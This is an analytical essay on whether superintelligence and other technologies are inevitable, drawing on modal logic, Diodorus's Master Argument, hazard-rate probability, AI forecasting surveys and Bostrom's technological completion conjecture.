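van Glabbeek and Höfner are blunt about fairness in general. They write that nothing in our understanding of the physical universe supports the belief that whoever tries often enough will succeed, and they consider the assumption unwarranted by default. One of the exceptions they allow is a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel. The sender repeats each message until an acknowledgement comes back, and engineers who check the protocol assume that the channel will not fail for ever. They have some reason to, because ordinary interference strikes more or less at random and has no tendency to hit every single attempt.

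Alice's refusals are different because they may all have the same cause. If she has made up her mind, the thousandth call is no more likely to succeed than the first. Repetition helps when attempts fail for unrelated reasons, but even then we have to calculate how the probabilities combine.

The paper's other leading example is Cateline, who wants to eat a croissant in Paris while Alice and Bob talk in London, where nothing they do affects her. A weaker assumption, which van Glabbeek and Höfner call *justness*, is enough to conclude that she will eat it. Justness means roughly that if a group of participants can act together, at least one of them will eventually do something. Cateline needs nobody else and has nothing competing for her time, so she will eat the croissant. Bob needs Alice, but she can satisfy the assumption by eating her apple, so justness doesn't guarantee that the two will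 act together.

An inventor who wants a device and already has the knowledge, tools and money to build it is in Cateline's position, while one who needs billions of dollars, advanced chips and a government's permission is in Bob's. Most arguments that superintelligence will come amount to saying that Bob has many numbers to ring, because if one funder or government refuses, another may agree, and competition gives each a reason to. These are good grounds for expecting somebody to take the option, but only if the funders and governments decide separately. If one treaty binds them all, or if the machine costs more than it is worth to any of them, having many to ask is little better than having one.

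### Plenitude and the Master Argument

The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and traced it back to Plato. In its temporal form, it holds that no genuine possibility stays unrealised forever. Łyczak (2022), writing about the version that Lovejoy ascribed to Leibniz, gives the equivalent claim that whatever always holds, holds necessarily. The principle implies that if nobody ever builds a superintelligent machine, it was never possible to build one.

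Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle accepted the principle. According to the encyclopedia article *Principle of plenitude*, Lovejoy thought he did not and cited a passage in the *Metaphysics* denying that everything possible must be actual. Hintikka argues in *Aristotelian Infinity* that Aristotle did accept it in some form. Either way, Aristotle supplied one of the best counterexamples. A cloak can be cut up, but it may wear out first and so never be cut.

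A defender can reply that the principle is about kinds of thing, so it is enough that someone cuts up a cloak at some time. This is plausible because there are many cloaks, but we know of only one human history, and it may end before a given technology is built. The principle also has trouble with possibilities that exclude each other. People might build a superintelligent machine at some time, or they might never build one. If both are genuine possibilities, one will stay unrealised. A defender can exempt the possibility of never building it, but then needs a reason that does not assume the machine will be built.

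Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician who died around 284 BCE, tried to prove something close to plenitude. His Master Argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* sets it out, relies on a conflict between three statements:

1. Every past truth is necessary.
2. The impossible does not follow from the possible.
3. Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

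Diodorus kept the first two, rejected the third, and concluded that the possible is whatever is or will be true. Nobody knows exactly how he derived the conflict among the three. The encyclopedia suggests a reconstruction using the example of someone who did no gymnastics as a child. This person could become an Olympic gymnast now only if their childhood had been different, and it is too late to change that, so becoming one is impossible.

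The reasoning is persuasive about gymnasts, but building a machine that somebody could start designing tomorrow does not require a different past. To cover that case, Diodorus has to count statements about the future among the past truths. Suppose nobody will ever build the machine. Then it was already true yesterday that nobody would. If every past truth is necessary, nothing can change that one, so building the machine is impossible.

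The medieval philosopher William of Ockham probably had the best reply. "It was true yesterday that nobody would build it" is only grammatically about the past. Its truth depends on what people do from now on, so it is not settled in the way that somebody's childhood is. Prior preferred to answer that it was not yet true yesterday that nobody would build it, because the matter was still open. Among the ancients, Panthoides rejected the necessity of the past, and the Stoic Chrysippus held that the impossible can follow from the possible.

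Even if the Master Argument succeeded, it would not help anyone forecast technology. On Diodorus's definition, Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can is true, but only because "can" now means "does or will". On the same definition, a child can become a grammarian only if the child at some time becomes one, regardless of talent. A finished design would be no evidence that a machine was possible, because one would first have to know that somebody was going to build it.

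### Degrees of inevitability

A single branch on which an outcome never happens is enough to refute the claim that it is strictly inevitable. Historians usually mean something looser when they call a war or a revolution inevitable. Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. On her account, an outcome is more necessary, and less contingent, the less it depends on initial conditions and on what happens along the way.

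A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, even if somebody nudges it on the way, while a pencil balanced on its point falls in a direction that depends on the slightest draught. Both obey the same laws, and both results have causes. An advantage of the account is that it works even if physics allows only one future. The tree then becomes a single line on which "possible", "eventual" and "inevitable" coincide, but we can still ask how different the start would have had to be for the result to change.

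How inevitable an outcome is depends on which disturbances one considers. A nudge won't change the marble's final position, but a hammer blow can. An invention might still be made despite the death of any one inventor, or even a world war, but not if industry collapsed. The claim that an invention was inevitable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which disturbances the invention would have withstood.

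Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on how one describes it. Whether two particular British airmen would make the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919 depended on the weather, their engines and their rivals' luck, but much less had to go right for somebody to fly across it nonstop at some time in the twentieth century. This is why claims about capabilities are usually more stable than claims about particular devices. Vinge relied on this difference as early as 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he held that the Singularity was more certain than the process that would produce it, and that the process was "not important".

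An outcome can be very probable without being stable. If a minister is almost certain to sign an order that nobody else can sign, the outcome is very probable but highly sensitive, because one change of mind would prevent it. Someone who has shown that a technology is likely still has to show that it would arrive by another route if the most likely one were closed.

### Inevitable by when, and for whom

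In *On Inevitability* (2026), Fernando Borretti complains that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen in that time, including human extinction, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. In terms of the tree, a capability is *n*-inevitable if every branch reaches it within *n* years. Whatever is 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable, but the reverse need not hold.

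If a capability is inevitable but has no deadline, there is often still some date, perhaps a very distant one, by which it is certain to be reached. This follows from Kőnig's lemma when time moves in steps and each moment has only finitely many possible successors. Suppose that every branch reaches the capability, but that no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. The tree of possible futures would then contain delays of every finite length and so, by the lemma, an endless delay. At least one branch would never reach the capability, which contradicts the assumption that every branch does.

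Someone who calls a capability inevitable but will not commit to any deadline must either allow infinitely many options at some moment or use a fairness condition to exclude endless delay. For example, if we toss a coin forever and rule out the sequence that is all tails, heads is inevitable, but no fixed number of tosses guarantees it.

Borretti applies the new term to the claim that human-level AI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable, and rejects both parts, asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" According to the essay, only two companies, both in the same city, are really at the frontier. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward, and so few people can do the work that the companies keep hiring them from each other.

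In Ben-Menahem's terms, this is an argument from sensitivity. If progress depends on so few firms and people, a small number of decisions could stop or slow it, and some branches would miss the deadline. This is a convincing objection to strict 5- or 10-inevitability. It is less convincing over fifty years, because the work may become cheaper and more people may learn to do it. Borretti also counts China as a participant in the race, so a decision by the two companies might not be enough. The essay argues that China and the West could agree to stop because neither wants to destroy itself. This would add branches without superintelligence to the tree, but it does not show how likely history is to follow one of them.

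"Inevitable" is also ambiguous about human choices. An outcome may be inevitable *whatever we do*, meaning that it occurs on every branch, whatever people choose. Or it may be inevitable only *given what we will do*, meaning that it occurs on every branch where people make the choices they will in fact make. The Lazy Argument, an ancient fallacy, rests on confusing the two. According to this argument, if a student is going to pass an exam, she will pass whether or not she studies, so she need not study. But perhaps she is going to pass only because she is going to study.

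"Inevitable given what we will do" is a much weaker claim, and it gets weaker the more of history we hold fixed. If we hold every choice and accident fixed, only the actual branch of history is left, and everything that happens counts as inevitable. Arguments from competition usually make this weaker kind of claim. They predict that companies and governments will choose to build the machine because each would lose by abstaining, not that they are unable to abstain.

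Whether a technology is inevitable also depends on who "we" are. A single engineer who resigns from an AI company may change nothing, because the company will hire someone else. The result might be different if all the engineers resigned, or if the governments concerned agreed on a ban. A chief executive may therefore be right to call a technology inevitable when a head of state would be wrong to say the same.

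### Five sentences

Borretti concedes that, given what we know of the limits of computation, "it is reasonable to think we can do better" than biological nervous systems. This is a claim of possibility, and it would remain true if nobody ever tried to build a machine that surpasses the brain. It is therefore consistent with the essay's main thesis that superintelligence is not inevitable.

Vinge's 1993 paper opens with a prediction: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." This is a prediction about the means, so it could be true even if people then decided not to use them. In symbols it is roughly F EF *p*, with a thirty-year limit on the F, meaning that on the actual branch there will be a time when people could create superhuman intelligence.

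In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that by 2025 the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini explain that Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and believed that human thought accelerated as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion. Such a law would allow no alternatives, so his prediction was a claim of 116-inevitability. 2025 has passed, and progress is fast but not infinitely fast.

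Kurzweil has called the Singularity our "destiny", which implies that it is inevitable. His evidence is a set of growth curves that run from the early universe to the microchip. These curves all describe the one course that history has taken. They may help to predict where that course leads, which would support a claim that the Singularity is eventual, but they cannot show that it is inevitable, because that would require every other possible course to lead there too.

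Vinge's claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" has the form of an inference from EF *p* to F *p*. He seems to have meant AF *p*, though, because he added that not even the fear of every government in the world could prevent it. Either way, the claim is an instance of the principle of plenitude and needs a fairness condition to be true. Competition, which Vinge relied on, only partly supports that condition, because it keeps people trying but doesn't ensure that any attempt succeeds.

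## What unlimited time does to probabilities

People who say that a technology will come some day often assume that anything possible will happen given enough time. Bostrom gives an example that makes this assumption attractive. We may be unable to say where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, yet easily predict that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, someone might have no idea whether people will build a certain machine this century but feel sure that they will within ten thousand years.

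Unlimited time does not guarantee that a feasible technology will be built, because people could always have the option to build it and never do so. It is more plausible that they will eventually build it if every year brings a new chance of success, but this still depends on how large those chances are and whether they shrink.

### A constant yearly chance

The *hazard rate* is the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of no success by the end of year *T* is the product

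(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_T).

Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent every year. The chance of a whole century without success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance of success is therefore about 63 per cent within a century, and over 99.99 per cent within a millennium. The average wait is a hundred years, and success is more likely than not by year 69. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent, these times are about ten times as long, but the chance of success still approaches 100 per cent over time, as it does with any constant hazard above zero.

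### Chances that shrink

Hazards need not stay constant. Researchers may try their best ideas first, and funders may lose patience, as they do in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. Suppose the hazard is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. Success is possible every year. The chance of no success is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × …

The 3/2 cancels the 2/3, the 4/3 cancels the 3/4, and so on. After *T* years, the product is 1/2 multiplied by (*T* + 2)/(*T* + 1), which approaches 1/2 as *T* grows, so people who kept trying forever would have an even chance of never succeeding.

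If the hazards are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of no success after *T* years is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(*T* + 1). This falls to zero, so success is certain in the limit. But the average wait in years is the sum of the chances of still waiting at the start of each year, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. Half of these searches succeed in the first year, but a few last long enough to make the average infinite. A search that has failed for a hundred years needs another 101 for an even chance of success.

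| Yearly hazard | No success in 100 years | No success ever | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0% | 100 years |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | just over 50% | 50% | infinite |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1% | 0% | infinite |

The hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 follow from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Someone who believes that the yearly chance of success is constant, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, should give the next year a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. The estimate falls because each failure is evidence that the task was hard from the start, not that it is getting harder.

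In general, if no single hazard equals 1, success is certain in the limit exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … comes to only about 0.64. Because 1 − *h* is never more than *e*^(−*h*), the chance of failure is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than 1/2, so the chance of success after that year is also less than 1/2. Since people may well reach that year without success, they may never succeed.

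Even a slow decline in the yearly hazard can make its sum finite. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, the sum over all years is 0.5, and the chance of never succeeding is about 61 per cent.

### Failures with a common cause

The product formula does not require the years to be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier failures. Independence matters when someone estimates each year's chance separately and then adds or multiplies the results. Suppose Bob keeps ringing Alice. There is an even chance that she has decided never to speak to him again, and otherwise she answers one call in ten. At the start, every call has a 5 per cent chance of being answered, and the sum of those chances over endless calls is infinite. Yet there is an even chance that she never answers. After twenty failed calls, the chance that she is still willing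 to talk has dropped to about 11 per cent, so the hazard for the next call is only about 1 per cent.

Doubt about whether a technology can be built works the same way. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that people can find a way to build a machine, and thinks that, if so, they have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year. The probability that the machine is possible but a century passes without success is 0.9 × 0.99^100, or about 0.33, and the probability that it is impossible is 0.1. After a century of failure, confidence that people can build it should therefore fall to 0.33/0.43, or about 77 per cent. After about 220 years, it should be 50 per cent.

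Only the years in which people try to build a technology count as evidence about whether it is possible. Nobody in the Middle Ages was working on an ultraintelligent machine, so the absence of one in 1400 is not evidence about whether one can be built.

### An event that ends the search

So far we have assumed that the search can continue forever. Now suppose that each year there is a 0.2 per cent chance of success and a 0.1 per cent chance of something that ends all development, such as a war that kills everyone, and that the two never happen in the same year. Each year then has a 0.3 per cent chance of bringing one or the other. Success accounts for two thirds of that chance, so the probability that the capability ever arrives is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. If nothing could end development, the probability would be 1.

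Waiting longer does not improve the odds. If neither event has happened after a thousand years, the chance that success comes first is still two thirds. Cutting both rates to a tenth would make the wait ten times as long without changing that chance. If human extinction is bound to happen eventually, as *On Inevitability* holds, a long future includes many chances of success but also an end to the search, and the technology will be built only if success comes first.

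Someone who expects a technology soon therefore has better grounds for saying it will eventually arrive than someone who expects it late. If the yearly chance of success is 10 per cent and the yearly chance of an ending is the same 0.1 per cent, the technology arrives with probability 99 per cent.

Doubt about feasibility lowers the figure further. If there is a 90 per cent chance that people can build the machine and a two-thirds chance that, if so, they build it before development ends, the chance that they ever build it is 60 per cent.

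If civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time, the probability of success still approaches 1, provided the hazard doesn't dwindle from one recovery to the next. The hazards then still sum to infinity.

### One capability and all of them

Suppose there are a hundred capabilities, each with a 99 per cent chance of being achieved some day. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are achieved is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a thousand capabilities it is about 0.004 per cent. On average, 99 per cent of them are still achieved, so it can be safe to predict that we will do nearly everything we could do, even when we will almost certainly not do all of it.

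Real capabilities are not independent. If only the end of civilisation could prevent them, they would all arrive or all fail together, and the chance of getting all of them could be as high as 99 per cent. But if each faces its own obstacles, such as a missing material for one and a lack of customers for another, the calculation with independent chances is a better guide. The universal claim therefore depends on the likely obstacles being shared.

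### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least as good as "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard.

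Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably meant at least 90 per cent would come true. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities up to 83 per cent, so the innovations on the main list had to be more likely than that.

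A 90 per cent success rate over 33 years corresponds to a constant hazard of nearly 7 per cent a year, compared with 1.8 per cent for the actual success rate.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication came true, against about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcast by satellite directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and cheap ground-based missile defence.

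Some of the failed predictions were only late. When Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the list again, he found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 per cent were close. The list included effective control of appetite and weight, which became much more realistic when US regulators approved the drug semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. Other innovations had stalled for lack of demand. The economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, "but we don't want them".

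Extending the 1.8 per cent into the future does not show that the rest of the list will eventually arrive. Suppose that half of a hundred innovations have a hazard of 5 per cent a year and half have a hazard of 0.5 per cent. After 33 years about 48 will have arrived, most of them from the first half. The average hazard of those still missing will have dropped from 2.75 to 1.3 per cent, although none of them has become harder. If a few of the missing ones are impossible, the average keeps falling towards zero and the list is never complete.

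Albright attributes the success in computing to trends already visible in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling, which let more people experiment and contribute, which in turn kept the trends going. In such a field, the hazard of any particular application tends to rise, at least while the trend lasts. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, a study of predictions made in the 1990s for 2020, finds a similar difference. The forecasts had an average accuracy of 0.76, and those about information technology were significantly more accurate than those about physical technology.

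Expertise seems to help little in predicting technology. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did only slightly better than other people, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

### What AI researchers expect, and on what condition

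*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023. One of its subjects is *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 per cent date had been 2060. The answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers gave a 50 per cent date of 2116 when the question was when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same achievement.

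The researchers were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so an unconditional forecast also requires an estimate of the chance of such a disruption. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 1 per cent a year. The chance of a disruption by 2047 would then be 21 per cent, and even if every disruption prevented the machines, the 50 per cent forecast would fall only to 39 per cent. By 2116 the chance of a disruption would be 61 per cent, so a forecast for that year with the same condition would exclude the more likely case, in which a disruption has occurred. The condition matters little over the next decade, but its importance grows with the time allowed, so it matters a great deal to a claim that something will be built "some day".

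It is also unclear what counts as a disruption. A nuclear war does, but a treaty banning advanced AI might not, because it could leave the rest of science untouched. People in the field no longer see such a ban as a remote possibility. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

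The survey's statistics cannot show how many researchers think the machines will never be built. To combine the answers, the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to them. This is a curve for waiting times in which the probability that the event has happened approaches 100 per cent as time passes, so by using it the analysts assumed that the machines would eventually be built.

A newer survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a panel in April and May 2026 whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be achieved and, separately, when. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would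 agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough forecast without the "if". (It is rough because medians of different questions need not fit together exactly.)

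| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Average yearly hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 2066–2100 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | |

The chance by 2050 is thus 40 per cent, not 50, and AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The last 20 per cent covers everyone's reasons for doubt, from slow progress to catastrophe to impossibility, which the survey does not separate. If slow progress accounted for all of it and the hazard stayed at 2 per cent, less than 3 per cent would remain by 2200, whereas if impossibility accounted for all of it, the 20 per cent would never shrink.

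These hazards are probably too low for the near future. The same panel predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was a task that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

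People who expected faster progress have also done fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group, mostly early in their careers in AI, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. If they are right, the hazard over the next few years is many times the 2 per cent implied by the panel's answers, and a war or collapse has much less time to happen first.

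## The technological completion conjecture

Surveys like these concern one capability at a time, whereas Bostrom's technological completion conjecture covers all the important ones and gives no dates. Bostrom predicts that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

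### What the wording covers

Bostrom first gives a more cautious version of the conjecture. If development "continues on a broad front", one might expect people to obtain *most* of the important basic capabilities in the long run. The conjecture itself is bolder because it replaces "most" with "all", so one exception would refute it. Its condition is also weaker, since it requires only that research not cease. A world that studied only medicine and weapons would meet that condition, though its development would hardly be on a broad front.

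Bostrom does not define "important" or "basic", or say how little research counts as "effectively" none. His examples of important new capacities include control of ageing and safe control of the brain circuits behind well-being. "Basic" presumably excludes special cases and combinations, such as crossing the Atlantic by air while playing the organ. Both words exclude trivial counterexamples. For example, nobody will ever copy Caesar's brain, though doing so breaks no law of nature, and a defender can answer that copying one particular brain is not a basic capability. But without definitions, a defender can also dismiss almost any other technology that is never built as not basic.

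A "possible" technology is one that is feasible in principle, whether or not people can reach it. The conjecture is ambitious because it implies that people who keep working will find a way to every important basic capability that nature allows. Nobody has shown, for example, that they will find a way to molecular manufacturing.

The conjecture requires only one technology for each capability, so it doesn't matter that nobody perfected the passenger airship. Bostrom also treats a technology as information. In his tractor example, the technology is the knowledge of how to make tractors, not a farmer's tractor, which is an artefact. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

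Funding decisions can speed up some capabilities and delay others, but if Bostrom is right, they cannot change which ones people eventually acquire. He also thinks that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen in another place and century, or be replaced by slow, gradual invention. In Ben-Menahem's terms, the eventual set of capabilities is stable even though the route to it is not.

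### Why a neglected capability should arrive anyway

Bostrom expects that even a capability funders ignore for centuries will eventually arrive in one of two ways. Work on other things may open an indirect route to it, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box whose volume represents all obtainable capabilities. Where one pours determines where the sand first piles up, but the box eventually fills if one keeps pouring.

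With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Development continues for as long as necessary.
2. Advances elsewhere keep making each neglected capability easier to obtain.
3. The effort required eventually falls below what somebody is willing to make.
4. No ban or other obstacle stops all such people for ever.
5. Therefore people eventually obtain every important basic capability.

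Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might depend on a technology too difficult for people ever to master, or on one that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. The sand analogy leaves out both possibilities, which would be like sealed compartments in the box that sand sliding off the pile could not enter.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) starts from the similar principle that people will develop any technology that physics allows if they invest sufficient resources. If "sufficient" means enough to succeed, this is true by definition. Bostrom requires only that efforts continue, which doesn't guarantee that they are large enough or aimed at the right thing.

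### Later versions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to the conjecture when discussing whether cutting funding for a dangerous field is futile. Even if cuts cannot prevent a capability forever, they can affect when it arrives and what is developed before it. The book's main argument does not depend on the conjecture. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs that argument from the variety of routes to superintelligence and the feedback by which intelligent systems improve themselves. Its conclusion about timing is only that superintelligence this century is a serious possibility.

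Bostrom's talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) gave a looser version of the conjecture, which says that "unless civilization collapses", people will develop "all possible general useful technologies". He used it to argue that if humanity must face the dangers of both nanotechnology and superintelligence, the only choice is which to face first. This version refers to technologies instead of capabilities, and it replaces the condition that research continues with the condition that civilisation does not collapse. If a world government peacefully closed every laboratory, research would cease without civilisation collapsing, so the talk's version would be false but the original would still hold.

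*Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the effective altruism (EA) Forum's wiki, loosens the claim further by extending it to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. The entry's edit history shows that an editor removed the words "important basic", and without them Caesar's brain is a counterexample to the claim.

| Version | If… | …then people will get |
| --- | --- | --- |
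| Bostrom, cautious | development continues on a broad front | most important basic capabilities |
| Bostrom, the conjecture | efforts do not effectively cease | all important basic capabilities |
| Bostrom, 2014 talk | civilisation does not collapse | all possible general useful technologies |
| EA Forum | efforts do not cease | all capabilities that physics allows |

Five years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues, by the same reasoning as the conjecture, that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

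*Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do with their lives at "technological maturity", when their control over nature is close to the greatest they could ever achieve. This definition allows for some feasible technologies never being built. Bostrom assumes technological maturity for a thought experiment, so the book adds little evidence that humanity will reach it.

### Does everything become easier?

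Bostrom's example of an insight that cannot stay secret supports the premise that neglected capabilities become easier to achieve. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make a bomb. Szilard might have kept quiet, and governments might have closed physics departments. But as general knowledge advanced, a good student could soon have made the discovery that had first taken a genius.

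Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. The principle has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties. General progress spreads ideas more reliably than it makes materials cheaper, so the premise is most likely to hold for capabilities that depend mostly on knowledge.

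Progress also spreads unevenly. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) confirms earlier findings that firms and countries develop new capabilities close to the ones they already have, and that unrelated specialisations are rare and tend to fail. Complex capabilities can become feasible as related knowledge accumulates. This is Bostrom's mechanism, but it works through related fields, so a capability with few links to existing ones would benefit much less.

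Physics may set a minimum effort for some capabilities. To study matter at the Planck energy, where gravity and quantum effects should be equally important, physicists would have to give each particle about 10¹⁵ times the energy that the Large Hadron Collider gives a proton. A ring with similar magnets would be thousands of light years around. A cleverer method may exist, but general progress does not guarantee one, and without it a tiny effort will never be enough.

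Bostrom has a good answer to anyone who says only that a technology is very hard. If people can do the work in manageable steps, its length is a reason to expect delay rather than failure. The difficult case is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot build from separately tested parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety mechanisms can make such systems less safe, because the added complexity creates new ways to fail. Bostrom replies that barriers of this kind would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to a transformed human condition. That is a fair reply to someone who predicts that progress in general will stall, but it does not justify the word "all", because one important capability whose only route was blocked would refute the conjecture.

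### Blocked lines and closed doors

A capability can also become easy to develop but never be developed, because nobody wants it or because somebody prevents it. Lack of interest is the weaker threat to the conjecture, because some people probably want any important capability, and a few are enough when little effort is needed. For example, nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, but American regulators approved a drug against it in 2018 because governments feared that someone might release the virus on purpose.

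The possibility that people will prevent some technologies is harder to dismiss. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn argument's condition, "technological development continues", is ambiguous. Development could continue along most lines while people deliberately left the dangerous ones alone. He proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. In his analogy, a mechanic can repair a car without replacing every part because she knows what each part does.

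Bostrom partly agrees. He calls a general halt to research "exceedingly unpromising" but thinks it sensible to discourage some particular lines, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. The disagreement is over whether a halt to one line can be permanent. A ban on one line gives up far less than a ban on all research, so more people might support it. But neighbouring sciences keep advancing, and if they make the banned work easier every decade, enforcement has to improve at least as quickly for the ban to last.

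A ban that can lapse is also less likely to survive over longer periods. If its risk of lapsing is a constant one in a thousand each year, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. But the risk may not stay constant, because institutions sometimes become more secure with age. If the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, the ban may well last for ever.

One capability that the conjecture predicts could prevent many others from being developed. Surveillance thorough enough to detect any forbidden experiment anywhere seems physically possible and is certainly important, so the conjecture implies that people will be able to do it. In a shorter essay, Bostrom notes that when a country stopped its own growth in the past, development continued elsewhere, and other countries eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A single world authority would have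 no outside competitor, and with good enough surveillance it might also be safe from revolt. If it permanently blocked one important capability but let other research continue, the conjecture would be false. If it stopped all research, the conjecture would not be refuted, because its condition that research continues would not be met.

Ćirković takes a fictional example from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which "tech locks" keep each community at a level of technology it has chosen. One tribe, for instance, crosses varieties of maize but never splices genes. The locks depend on a database of all human technologies, so somebody in that world already knows how to splice genes. The novel therefore describes a limit on using a capability that already exists, and the conjecture allows such limits.

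### Can anything refute it?

The conjecture has the same logical form as "for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it". If no acid that chemists have tried dissolves a metal, they may not have found the right one, and if all known metals dissolve, a metal discovered later may not. No list of observations can settle such a claim. When a capability has not arrived, a defender of the conjecture can always say "not yet", or decide that it was unimportant or physically impossible.

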